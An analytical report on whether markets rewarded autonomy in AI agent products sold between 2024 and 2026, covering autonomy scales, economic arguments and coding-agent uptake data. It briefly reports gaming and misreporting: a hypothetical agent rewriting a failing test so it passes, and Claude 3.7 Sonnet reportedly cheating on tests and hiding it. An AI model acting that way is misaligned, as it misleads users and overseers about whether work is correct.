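# Do markets reward autonomy in AI products? The evidence from agents sold between 2024 and 2026

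## What are agentic AI products, and how does their autonomy differ?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, over several steps toward a goal. Agents are usually contrasted with tool AI, which gives information or proposals and leaves every action to a person. Between late 2024 and the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many smaller companies sold agents that write software, operate web browsers, research questions and do office work. Years before these products existed, writers on AI safety predicted that competition would favour agents over tools. Checking that prediction against the market requires a way to tell which of two products is more autonomous, which is harder than it seems.

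Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, begins by acknowledging that "agent" has no agreed definition. It adopts one close to the wording above and mentions a shorter one from the programmer Simon Willison, who says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

### The agent loop

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file by itself, so the software around it, called a harness, does that. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt containing the user's request, a list of tools, the permission rules and a description of the working folder. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command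 that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no further tool request. That message may be a report of finished work or a question for the user.

In Codex, a turn covers everything between the user's message and the reply, and can contain hundreds of tool calls. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version and continues.

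Suppose an online shop takes 10% off orders of $100 or more. A software test, a short program that checks another program's output, places an order of exactly $100, gets no discount and fails.

With a chat assistant, the programmer copies the error message and the relevant code into a window. The model suggests changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". The programmer makes the change, runs the test and, if it fails again, pastes in the new error. This is also a loop, but the programmer has to carry out every step between the model's suggestions.

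Some agents carry out a task themselves but ask for approval before each step. To fix a failing test, for example, such an agent asks the programmer for permission to run the test, reads the file and shows the line it wants to change. Once the programmer approves, it makes the change, runs the test again and reports that it passes. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code works this way by default.

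If the programmer switches on auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking permission for each step, they can give the same agent one sentence of instruction and leave. Google built its coding agent Jules to work while the programmer was away. Jules copied the customer's code to a virtual machine in Google's cloud and worked there, according to The Letter Two's *Google’s Jules Coding Agent Exits Beta, Joins the AI Coding Arms Race* (2025). But an agent could also make the test pass by rewriting it to expect no discount. A programmer who was away would have to find that change in the finished work, without the chance to reject it that comes with approving each edit.

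The model can be identical in all three cases. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, conclude from cases like this that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can make even a very capable agent consult its user before every action. Anthropic treats autonomy as the combined result of the model's behaviour, the product's design and the user's habits of oversight. On either view, knowing a product's name and which model it uses is not enough to tell how autonomous it is.

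### Four dimensions of autonomy

Autonomy is how much a system does and decides between human inputs. It has four dimensions: how long the system works unattended, how much it can do without approval, how much it can access, and how much it does unprompted.

How long an agent can work on its own is the easiest aspect of autonomy to advertise. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) recounts that when the site tried the agent mode of Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, tasks tended to stop after a few minutes. It also reports OpenAI's promise that the mode's successor for office tasks, ChatGPT Work, could stay with a project for hours. But Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn.

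A product's freedom from approval depends on which actions a person must approve. Many products need approval for some actions but not others. The ChatGPT agent that OpenAI launched in 2025 browsed and calculated freely but asked for approval before any action with consequences, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*.

Scope of access covers the files, accounts and money an agent can use. Codex receives a list of the folders it may write to, but Bolin points out that the restrictions apply only to the command tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a customer adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Two customers may therefore have given the same product very different access.

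Initiative is about who starts the work. Most agents wait for a request, but OpenAI's dots, personal assistants that run continuously, look for things to do. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from OpenAI, describes an example in which a dot finds a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

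A product can rank high on one dimension of autonomy and low on another. A deep-research tool may read sources for a long time without supervision but have no power to change anything, while a browser agent may work for two minutes and spend money. OpenAI sold one of each in early 2025. According to The Decoder, Deep Research could not interact with websites, and Operator, the browser agent, could not analyse data. Dots combine high initiative with very wide access, since they connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), but the user still reviews and approves every purchase. Any ranking of these products depends on how much weight someone gives to time spent reading unsupervised compared with making a payment unsupervised.

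### Why there is no agreed scale

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. They illustrate every level with the same request, for a study of generative AI's economic impact in the United States.

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on demand.
- Level 2, collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.
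- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for preferences and expertise. The user can comment or pause the work but may have no means of taking control.
- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it meets a blocker, such as a missing password, or needs a signature on a consequential action.
- Level 5, observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

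They place Operator at level 2. They propose testing an agent by first running it without help, then adding human involvement step by step until it passes a set threshold of success. The least involvement it needs determines its level. This procedure is hard to reconcile with their claim that autonomy is separate from capability, because a product with a stronger model would need less help and get a higher autonomy level, even if its design hadn't changed.

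In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assess an agent by reading its code, without running it. They score five attributes as lower, middle or higher. Two concern impact: what actions the agent can take, and in what environment. Three concern oversight: how fixed its workflow is, how often it consults a person, and how well people can observe it. Three researchers scored ten applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents.

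Their results show that the dimensions can vary separately in code, as they do in products. GPT-Academic scored in the highest band for actions, environment and flow of work, yet it always consults a human. AutoTx scored in the middle on those three attributes and never consults one. The three researchers' scores reached 0.64 overall on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement between raters and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement was only 0.30 on what actions a system can take, which is an important part of measuring autonomy. This was partly because developers add their own tools, which the framework's code does not reveal.

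Ranked levels of autonomy have worked in other fields. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five user roles, traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea teleoperation and cites the levels of driving automation as an anchor for regulation. But agents, unlike cars, do many kinds of jobs, and the scales for them measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts existing scales by whether they are based on the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) adds a scale from AL0 to AL4 based on the authority to carry out tasks, break them down, start them and change the terms of the collaboration. An agent can have different levels on this scale for different tasks.

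Feng and colleagues object that inspecting an agent's code misses how the user and agent interact, and Cihon and colleagues largely concede this. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. They answer that it might depend on what the actions are, and better data would not settle the question. It is safer to compare products on one dimension of autonomy at a time.

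### The product families

Coding agents read, write, run and test software. Some, like Claude Code and the command-line version of Codex, work on the programmer's own machine. Others work in the cloud and return a finished change, which is what "asynchronous" means in Google's *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone*. Coding agents have an advantage in verifiability, meaning how easily a person or an automatic test can tell whether a result is right. A failing test can be rerun to see whether it now passes, although, as in the shop example, a pass can mislead.

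Computer-use agents operate a graphical screen by clicking and typing, as a person would. Browser agents are computer-use agents confined to a web browser. Google's Project Mariner, for example, took a screenshot, identified the text and buttons on it, then clicked or typed. *Project Mariner is dead, but Google's browser-controlling AI plans are not* (Thubron, 2026) says this process can be slow, expensive and prone to mistakes. But an agent that works this way can in principle use any website made for people, without a special connection to it.

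Deep-research tools search and read many sources without supervision, then return a report. OpenAI and Google both sold one called Deep Research. The main risk to the user is a wrong claim in the report, which does harm only when somebody relies on it.

Work agents carry out multi-step office tasks across a user's files and applications. *Google sunsets Project Mariner as AI agent race shifts to OpenClaw-style tools* (The Indian Express, 2026) explains that Anthropic built Claude Cowork from Claude Code for people who do not want to open a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The article also contrasts browser agents with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that controls a computer through typed commands and does not need to view the screen. ChatGPT Work and dots are also work agents, though the categories overlap, and a dot can, for example, hand a job to Codex.

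### Launches and withdrawals, October 2024 to December 2026

- October 2024: Anthropic offered developers a test version of computer use, which let its Claude model operate a screen.
- December 2024: Google announced Project Mariner, one of the first browser agents in Thubron's account.
- January and February 2025: OpenAI released Operator and then Deep Research, and Anthropic previewed Claude Code.
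- April 2025: OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex, by Bolin's dating.
- July 2025: OpenAI merged Operator and Deep Research into ChatGPT agent.
- August 2025: Jules left its test phase, and Google introduced paid tiers.
- October 2025: OpenAI released Atlas for Apple's macOS; BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) notes that it never reached another operating system.
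- November 2025: Google launched Antigravity, a coding environment built around agents.
- January 2026: Anthropic previewed Claude Cowork.
- May 2026: Google shut Mariner on the 4th. Later that month it announced Antigravity 2.0 and retired Gemini CLI, its earlier command-line agent, for consumers, as The Next Web's *Antigravity turns into a full agentic development platform* (2026) reports.
- July 2026: OpenAI released ChatGPT Work and announced the end of Atlas.
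- August 2026: Atlas was due to stop working on the 9th, the date in OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.
- September 2026: OpenAI introduced dots at its developer conference.
- November 2026: Google closed Jules after less than two years, according to Hale (2026), in *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent*.
- December 2026: OpenAI extended dots to its $20-a-month Plus plan.

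Some companies withdrew a product in this list but kept its function. Google moved Mariner's technology into other products, and OpenAI moved Atlas's browser work into ChatGPT and Codex.

### What the usual figures count

Weekly active users is one of the two main numbers companies use to report the success of these products. It counts the accounts that used a product at least once in a week, as the company defines use. An account that tried one prompt counts the same as one that ran an agent all week. The number also combines paying and non-paying customers. RTTNews gives OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT as 1.2 billion weekly active users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every twelve users. Neither figure measures how many of them gave an agent a task. OpenAI switched dots on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, so a count of accounts with access would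 also include people who never asked for one.

Run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A company that takes in $10 million in June can announce a run rate of $120 million, but if half its customers leave in July, its revenue for the year will be far lower. Run rate also leaves out the company's costs. Bundling makes revenue harder to interpret too. Plus subscribers can create their first dot at no extra cost, as Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports, so their $20 a month cannot show how much they value dots.

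Uptake means sustained use or spending after launch, rather than sign-ups, downloads or publicity. It is the better measure because it filters out launch-week curiosity, but it takes months to observe and can be hard to track when a company merges one product into another. Someone who used Atlas to fill in forms and now does so in ChatGPT looks like a lost user of the first and an ordinary user of the second. Uptake also does not show how much autonomy customers allow. A customer who approves every command a coding agent runs counts the same as one who approves none.

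## What does the claim that markets reward autonomy say, and what would test it?

Long before companies sold AI agents, the independent researcher Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that markets would prefer agents to tool AI. He was replying to an idea he traces to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's model of a safe AI was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. Karnofsky observed that most software first calculates the best action and then either displays it or carries it out, so a programmer could build even a very advanced AI that only displays it.

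### Outcomes and bottlenecks

Gwern objects that people want outcomes, and advice is a poor substitute. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach the destination, preferably without driving. A trader wants profits more than excellent tips about which share to hold for a few microseconds. All else equal, a product that delivers the outcome should sell better than one that explains how to get it.

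He adds an argument about speed, which rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. Take a process that lasts an hour, half of it the software's work and half a person's. Even if the software becomes instantaneous, the person still needs 30 minutes, so the process runs at most twice as fast. In general, if the person accounts for a fraction h of the original time and the software becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

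1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

which can never exceed 1/h. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where firms compete over tiny fractions of a second and cannot afford to wait for a person.

The person's share of the delay also grows as the software improves. At the start, removing the person would double the speed. Once the software is ten times faster, the process takes 33 minutes, 30 of which are spent on the person's part, and removing the person would make it 11 times faster. Gwern thinks gains like this may justify replacing people even with an AI that is worse in many other respects. Sometimes the person also makes the results worse. He reports that in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, human players once added a good deal by choosing among the program's suggestions, but from about 2007 their mistakes, even misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games.

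Reducing human time speeds up the process even if some human time remains. If the person in the hour-long process spends six minutes checking the finished result, and software does everything else instantly, the process becomes ten times faster. Google's Jules worked this way, completing a change alone and returning it to the programmer. Its sales would be evidence for agents over tool AI, but they would not show that customers wanted to give up the final check.

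Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data and decide how long to compute learns more efficiently. He reasons that an agent should never do worse than a tool, since it can always refrain from acting. So a customer can buy an agent and use it only for advice, and that sale would not be evidence of demand for autonomy.

### "Unless they're considerably worse"

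Gwern expects buyers to systematically prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". He lists forces that may slow or stop adoption, such as regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger that many systems fail at once, but he maintains that the pressure toward agents will always exist.

The claim allows so many exceptions that it could survive almost any result. If an agent sells, that shows buyers prefer agents, and if it fails, it must have been considerably worse or hindered by a regulator. Creationists similarly charged that the theory of evolution is a tautology because "the fittest" just means whatever survives, a complaint that Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, describes as an old saw. For both organisms and products, the answer is to measure quality separately from success, and before it.

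Gwern gives no threshold for "considerably worse", but a simple calculation gives a rough one. Suppose reviewing each of an agent's jobs takes half an hour and catches every mistake, while an uncaught mistake takes five hours to repair. Skipping the review then saves time only if fewer than one job in ten contains a mistake. If the repair takes fifty hours, the limit drops to one job in a hundred. An agent that is reliable enough to draft memos unsupervised can therefore be far too unreliable to pay invoices that way.

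If the claim is right, an autonomous agent that makes more mistakes than a supervised rival should still win customers, as long as its mistakes stay below the limit. If buyers who knew the error rates kept choosing the supervised product, Gwern would be wrong about what they want.

### How large the incentive could be

For RAND, an American research organisation, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, modelled the difference between two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, firms can also employ AI agents as workers and researchers, and can add more of them by buying computing power. In slightly simplified notation, the two economies produce

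- Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)
- Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and N is the number of agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, and α is capital's share of output. If α is one third, adding enough agents to double the effective workforce raises output by about 59%, not counting the new technology that AI researchers produce.

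Sytsma ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6), and by 2045 its economy was about 3.6 times as large. Tool World did better in about 2% of runs, all of them with inefficient agents and little computing power.

Much of this result follows from the model's set-up. Sytsma calls the gap unsurprising, since human population growth limits Tool World by definition. The model also assumes that developers have made agents safe, that the transition costs nothing, and that agents can substitute perfectly for people. It sets the minimum value of ω at 1, so that every agent is at least as productive as an average worker, although Sytsma acknowledges that existing systems may fall short of this. In Gwern's terms, the model starts after agents have stopped being considerably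 worse. It can estimate what agents would then be worth to a whole economy, but not whether a firm choosing software in 2025 should have bought one. An early market also might not show large gains, because the model's gains are marginal when agents make up between 10% and 50% of researchers and become large only above 90%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could kill everyone, make a simpler argument about incentives. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that AI companies are building agents because it "makes business sense", users want them and investors are excited. Their evidence is a January 2025 prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and similar announcements from Microsoft, xAI and Google.

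These announcements are good evidence of what sellers hoped to sell but much weaker evidence of what customers wanted, particularly since a company that raises money on the promise of agents has a reason to build them before customers ask for them. Only later data on use and spending can show whether customers wanted agents.

### The case for reliability and control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect market forces to favour AI that people can control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to spread.

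Narayanan and Kapoor start from what they call the capability-reliability gap, meaning that a system may be able to do a task but not dependably enough for anyone to rely on it. They call this gap a major barrier to useful agents. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradual improvement because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Booking travel or answering customers is less dangerous, but mistakes are still serious enough to make learning on the job difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor have since co-written a paper on how to evaluate agents. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2026), they want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability lags.

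Longer unattended work widens the gap. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time, if errors are independent and it never corrects one. A person who checks the work every ten steps can stop an early mistake from spoiling the rest. Leaving the agent unattended for longer therefore saves the customer time but requires the agent to be more reliable.

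Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying. They expect organisations to trust a system with consequential work only after it has done well on less important jobs. For example, a robot that broke traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips quickly would be redesigned long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the self-driving car industry, where they believe safety partly explains why some companies did better than others. Waymo was known for caution, had the best safety results and pulled ahead. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though their eventual effect on the company was unclear.

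That may be right, but four companies are a small sample, and regulators, not passengers, took away Cruise's licence. The example also doesn't establish a preference for human control. When the essay appeared, Waymo had the best safety record and was carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel, while Tesla still required its customers to supervise their cars. Companies may need reliability in order to sell autonomy, in which case the two would increase together.

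Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a market that failed to reward safety. TikTok's success pushed rival social networks to rely more on algorithmic recommendations, and researchers still disagree about how much harm these feeds do. After a car crash, people can usually identify the product that failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Harm from a recommendation feed is much harder to trace. Harm from agents could be easy or hard to trace. If an agent deletes a folder, it's clear which agent did it, but a subtle error in a spreadsheet may surface months later, when it's no longer obvious who or what caused it.

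They agree with Gwern on one important point. If a person must approve every action, they write, the benefits of automation shrink so much that either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe product wins. They recommend other controls instead, such as audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, minimal access, actions that users can reverse, and automatic shut-offs. An agent with all of these might work for hours without asking permission, but perhaps with narrower access than a product that asks at every step.

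Both views are therefore consistent with a market in which the use of agents grows and approval prompts disappear. They disagree about an agent that saves time but is somewhat less reliable or harder to control than its rival. Gwern expects it to win unless the shortfall is large, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect customers to hold back until its maker has fixed the problem. Eric Drexler is more sceptical than either side that agents will win. In his reading list, Gwern summarises Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as predicting that narrow tool AI will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

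### Three claims in one

"Markets reward autonomy" can mean at least three things, and each makes a different prediction about the products sold between 2024 and 2026.

- Some autonomy beats none. Agents should take customers from chat assistants and suggestion tools that do the same kind of work, and those customers should actually let them act. It would count against the claim if most people bought agents and used them for advice, or tried them and went back.
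- More autonomy always beats less. Within each product family, whichever agent works longer, asks less, reaches more accounts or starts more work unprompted should gain on the others. Makers that add approval steps should lose customers. A single clear counterexample refutes "always", though a weaker tendency could survive several. The tendency might also hold for one dimension of autonomy and fail for another, for example if customers welcomed longer runs but refused to hand over their bank details.
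- Competition pushes toward systems with open-ended goals of their own. An open-ended goal has no point at which the work is finished, and a goal is a system's own if no user gave it. For the record to support this claim, buyers would have to favour products that pursue such goals, or the training that makes products sell would have to produce them as a side effect.

Customers can want agents that act without wanting agents that have goals of their own. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it implausible that people will collectively stop short of "fully agentic" AI. Citing Gwern, it gives as a reason that agents are desirable because they can do things. But a coding agent that repairs a failing test can do things too, and it stops when the test passes because its customer has paid for one finished job. High-frequency trading programs act without approval all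 day, but within narrow limits on what they may do. Their success is evidence that some firms will pay for speed and freedom from approval, but not that those firms want software that chooses its own objectives.

Customers may have good reason to avoid such software. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that agents trained by trial and error to maximise a single objective over a long period will be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended real situations. If so, ordinary competition would remove them from the market.

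Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants this, so their argument does not depend on demand for open-ended goals. Their example is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated to make software pass its tests and, according to some users, then hid the cheating. Customers wanted working code, and Anthropic did not want a model that cheated. But a model that cheats on an assigned test is still trying to pass that test, which is very different from having an open-ended goal. Because the argument is about a by-product of training, testing it requires evidence about how models behave, and sales figures could not settle it.

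### Splitting the change in autonomy

The first two claims concern which products gain, so it helps to be exact about what a rise in average autonomy would mean. Evolutionary economists use a formula called the Price equation, after the theorist George Price, to separate two ways in which an average can change. Either some members of a population grow faster than others, or the members themselves change. Andersen and Holm (2014), in *The signs of change in economic evolution*, write it as

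Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + E(ω × Δz)

For AI products, z is a product's autonomy and z̄ is the average across the market, weighted by market share. A product's relative growth, ω, is its growth divided by the growth of the whole market. The covariance, Cov(ω, z), is the selection effect, which is positive when products with more autonomy tend to grow faster. The other term is the average change in autonomy within products, weighted by share and relative growth.

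Consider an invented market with three products.

| Product | Share before | Autonomy | Growth factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.3750 |
| Supervised agent | 0.30 | 2 | 3 | 0.5625 |
| Unattended agent | 0.10 | 5 | 1 | 0.0625 |

Average autonomy starts at 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.7. The supervised agent triples its sales while sales of the other two stay the same, so the market grows by a factor of 1.6. With the new shares, average autonomy is about 1.81. No product has changed, so selection accounts for the whole increase of 0.11.

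But the most autonomous product gained no sales, and its share fell from 10% to about 6%. The average rose because the adviser lost even more share. This market supports the claim that some autonomy beats none but contradicts the claim that more always beats less, though someone who saw only the average might think it supported both.

Andersen and Holm also recommend looking at the variance of autonomy, which in this example falls from 1.41 to 0.90 because the market has moved toward the middle product. They call this stabilising selection, in which a population loses its outliers and gathers around a favoured value. We would expect this pattern if customers want agents that work alone for a while and then check in.

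Now suppose the maker of the supervised agent also raises its autonomy from 2 to 3. The average then rises to 2.375 instead of 1.81. Selection between products still contributes about 0.11 of the 0.675 increase, and the change within the supervised agent contributes about 0.56, or five sixths.

The larger part can also be evidence of demand, because makers often change products when customers ask them to or when they fear losing sales to a competitor. Andersen and Holm note that change within firms is often a reaction to selection pressure, and Andersen warns in *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis* that selection and innovation need not be independent. But a maker could also add autonomy to impress investors or because its engineers found the problem interesting. The equation cannot distinguish these motives, though other evidence might, such as whether customers had requested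 the change and whether they used the new setting.

The result also depends on how autonomy is scored. If the unattended agent scores 9 instead of 5 and the rest of the example's first version is unchanged, average autonomy falls from 2.1 to 2.06. The selection effect changes sign even though the products' ranking stays the same. This kind of calculation is therefore safest with a natural unit, such as minutes of unattended work.

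Products also enter and leave the market, as Operator and Project Mariner did, and Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, accounts for this with separate terms for entry and exit. Holm adds that selection can work on a trait only if the trait is reasonably persistent. A firm's productivity may persist for years, but an AI company can change an agent's default permissions overnight. The method works best for movements of labour between firms and captures competition for market share poorly, and studies that measure firms by their sales usually find weak selection effects. A small selection effect for AI products would therefore be weaker evidence against Gwern's claim than it first appears.

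### Rival explanations

Even a large, well-measured selection effect would not prove that customers were choosing autonomy. Sober illustrates the problem with a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. All the round marbles happen to be red and all the square ones some other colour, so only red marbles pass through, but they pass because of their shape. A round green marble would have passed too. The corresponding question for an agent is whether it would have sold just as well with less autonomy and everything else unchanged. At least five other features could explain the effect.

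- Capability: customers may choose an agent because its model writes better code, and merely tolerate its autonomy. The two are easy to confuse because long tasks seem to call for both. Yudkowsky and Soares treat METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete as a sign of growing initiative, but a model that can finish a long task can also ask permission at every step. Comparing products that use the same model with different degrees of autonomy would help to separate them.
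- Price: an agent may simply cost less than a rival product or a person's time. If its advantage disappears when prices are equal, customers were buying the discount.
- Distribution: a company with a billion users can put a new agent in front of them all, or switch it on by default, as OpenAI did with dots for ChatGPT Enterprise. Biologists face a similar problem when one plant outgrows another because it landed in better soil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* distinguishes such differences in environment from differences in the organisms' own capacities, and only the latter count as natural selection.
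- Subsidy: a seller can charge less than an agent costs to run and let investors cover the loss. Customers' use is then real, but it may not survive a price that pays the bills. A cheap product that covers its costs has no such problem, which is why subsidy needs separate treatment from price.
- Verifiability: customers may hand over work when they can check the result cheaply. In the earlier example, an automatic test that replaced half an hour of human review would remove most of the reason to supervise the agent at all. If coding agents thrived while equally autonomous browser agents struggled, the difference could lie in the work rather than the products, and autonomy would be worth paying for mainly where mistakes are easy to find.

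## How far did coding agents displace less autonomous coding tools?

Programmers could choose among AI tools with different levels of autonomy, often from the same company and on the same subscription. Coding is therefore a good market for testing whether customers preferred some autonomy to none, and whether they later preferred more.

### From autocomplete to finished changes

Microsoft's GitHub Copilot made AI autocomplete popular. The programmer types part of a line, the software suggests the rest, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. This is tool AI, since no suggestion enters the program unless the programmer accepts it. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, calls its version Tab, after the key. Michael Truell, who runs Cursor, writes in *The third era of AI software development* (2026) that Tab was best at repetitive, predictable code.

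Chat inside the editor could write a whole function, but the programmer still had to put it in the right place and run it.

Agents in the editor or the terminal took over those steps under the developer's supervision. Truell calls them synchronous because the developer stays involved throughout. He thinks a person can work with only a few of them at a time, partly because they all have to share one computer's resources.

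Cloud agents avoid that limit because each has its own virtual machine. An agent may work for hours before returning a change with logs, video recordings or a live preview. The change usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed edit that someone can inspect before merging it into the project's code.

Adding a field to an online form might take dozens of accepted completions with an autocomplete tool, half a dozen requests to a chat assistant, a handful of approvals with an agent that asks permission, or one instruction and one review with a more autonomous agent. Human input becomes less frequent as autonomy increases, but a person can still reject the most autonomous agent's work.

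### The growth of Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic released Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. Its annualized revenue was reportedly above $200 million by July, and Anthropic announced that it reached $1 billion in November. In February 2026, while announcing a $30 billion funding round, Anthropic said the figure was more than $2.5 billion and had more than doubled in the six weeks since the start of the year, which implies that it was at most about $1.25 billion at New Year. Weekly active users doubled over the same period, which suggests that most of the new revenue came from new users rather than from higher spending by existing ones.

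The company published these figures itself while it was seeking investors. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus reportedly gives no newer revenue figure for Claude Code, so any later number is an outside estimate.

OpenAI publishes user numbers for Codex instead of revenue. Its *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly active users at the start of June, over six times as many as when the desktop app came out in February, which implies roughly 800,000 then. OpenAI's figure for early March was 1.6 million (Kahn, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, 2026), and Sam Altman announced 3 million on April 8. He marked the occasion by resetting customers' usage limits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI Codex celebrates 3 million weekly users* (2026). The reset would itself have encouraged use.

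About a fifth of the June users did office work other than programming. That leaves around 4 million developers, nearly five times the February total even if every February user was a developer. Many of them were letting agents work unattended for at least part of the day. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that over 60% of Codex users ran two or more tasks at once at some point on a given day, up from fewer than half in mid-April.

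Growth on this scale is strong evidence that programmers wanted agents, but it doesn't show whether they stopped using less autonomous tools, since a programmer could subscribe to Claude Code and keep using autocomplete.

### Which products gained and lost developers

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports lower figures, with 59% of respondents using agents at work, up from 31% in 2025, and 40% of developers using them daily. The exact level is uncertain because the surveys drew on different people and JetBrains counted agents "in one form or another". Agent use clearly rose fast, though Stack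 Overflow's article describes it as mostly monitored.

JetBrains also asked about individual products.

| Product | Used at work, January 2026 | Used at work, May–July 2026 | Had heard of it, January 2026 | Had heard of it, May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% | – | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% (a year before the latest survey) | 21% | – | 79% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% | 27% | 65% |
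| Cursor | 18% | 12% | 69% | 75% |
| Google Antigravity | about 6% | 6% | 29% | 47% |

Claude Code has overtaken Copilot, the product most associated with autocomplete. This is consistent with agents displacing less autonomous tools, but Copilot also had agents by 2026, and JetBrains did not report which Copilot features people used. Developers could name more than one product, so some who took up Claude Code may have kept using Copilot. Still, 31% of all developers now used Claude Code more than any other AI coding tool.

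Awareness of both Codex and Antigravity grew a lot, so measuring use among developers who had heard of each product helps separate demand from publicity. The proportion using Codex rose from about 11% to 25%, while the proportion using Antigravity fell from about 21% to 13%.

More autonomy did not reliably bring more users. Cursor launched a new version of its cloud agents in February 2026 and then lost a third of its share among developers, while Claude Code, which by default asks permission before acting, more than doubled its own. Cursor's losses were heaviest in China, where its share fell from 28% to 16%, so local conditions may have mattered more than the design of its agents. Cursor also remained a valuable business, and SpaceX agreed in June to buy it for $60 billion, according to Amplifying (2026), a firm that tracks coding agents.

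JetBrains sells competing tools and offers several of these agents in its own editors. It adjusted the results for respondents' familiarity with its products, which should reduce bias but may not remove it.

### Autocomplete against agents inside Cursor

Claude Code and Copilot differ in price, model and reputation as well as autonomy. Comparing features within one product avoids some of these differences, since all its users have already chosen the brand. Cursor is the clearest case. Truell writes that it had about 2.5 Tab users for every agent user in March 2025. By February 2026 it had two agent users for every Tab user, and most customers never pressed the Tab key.

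The ratio of agent users to Tab users rose fivefold, but this does not show whether Tab, Cursor's autocomplete, lost users. If Cursor began with 100,000 agent users and 250,000 Tab users, and agent users grew fivefold to 500,000, the new ratio would imply 250,000 Tab users, the same as before. Tab lost users only if agent users grew less than fivefold. Truell reports that agent "usage" grew more than 15 times in a year, but does not say whether he means people or requests. If he means people, the number of Tab users tripled, and agents overtook Tab mainly by attracting a larger share of new customers.

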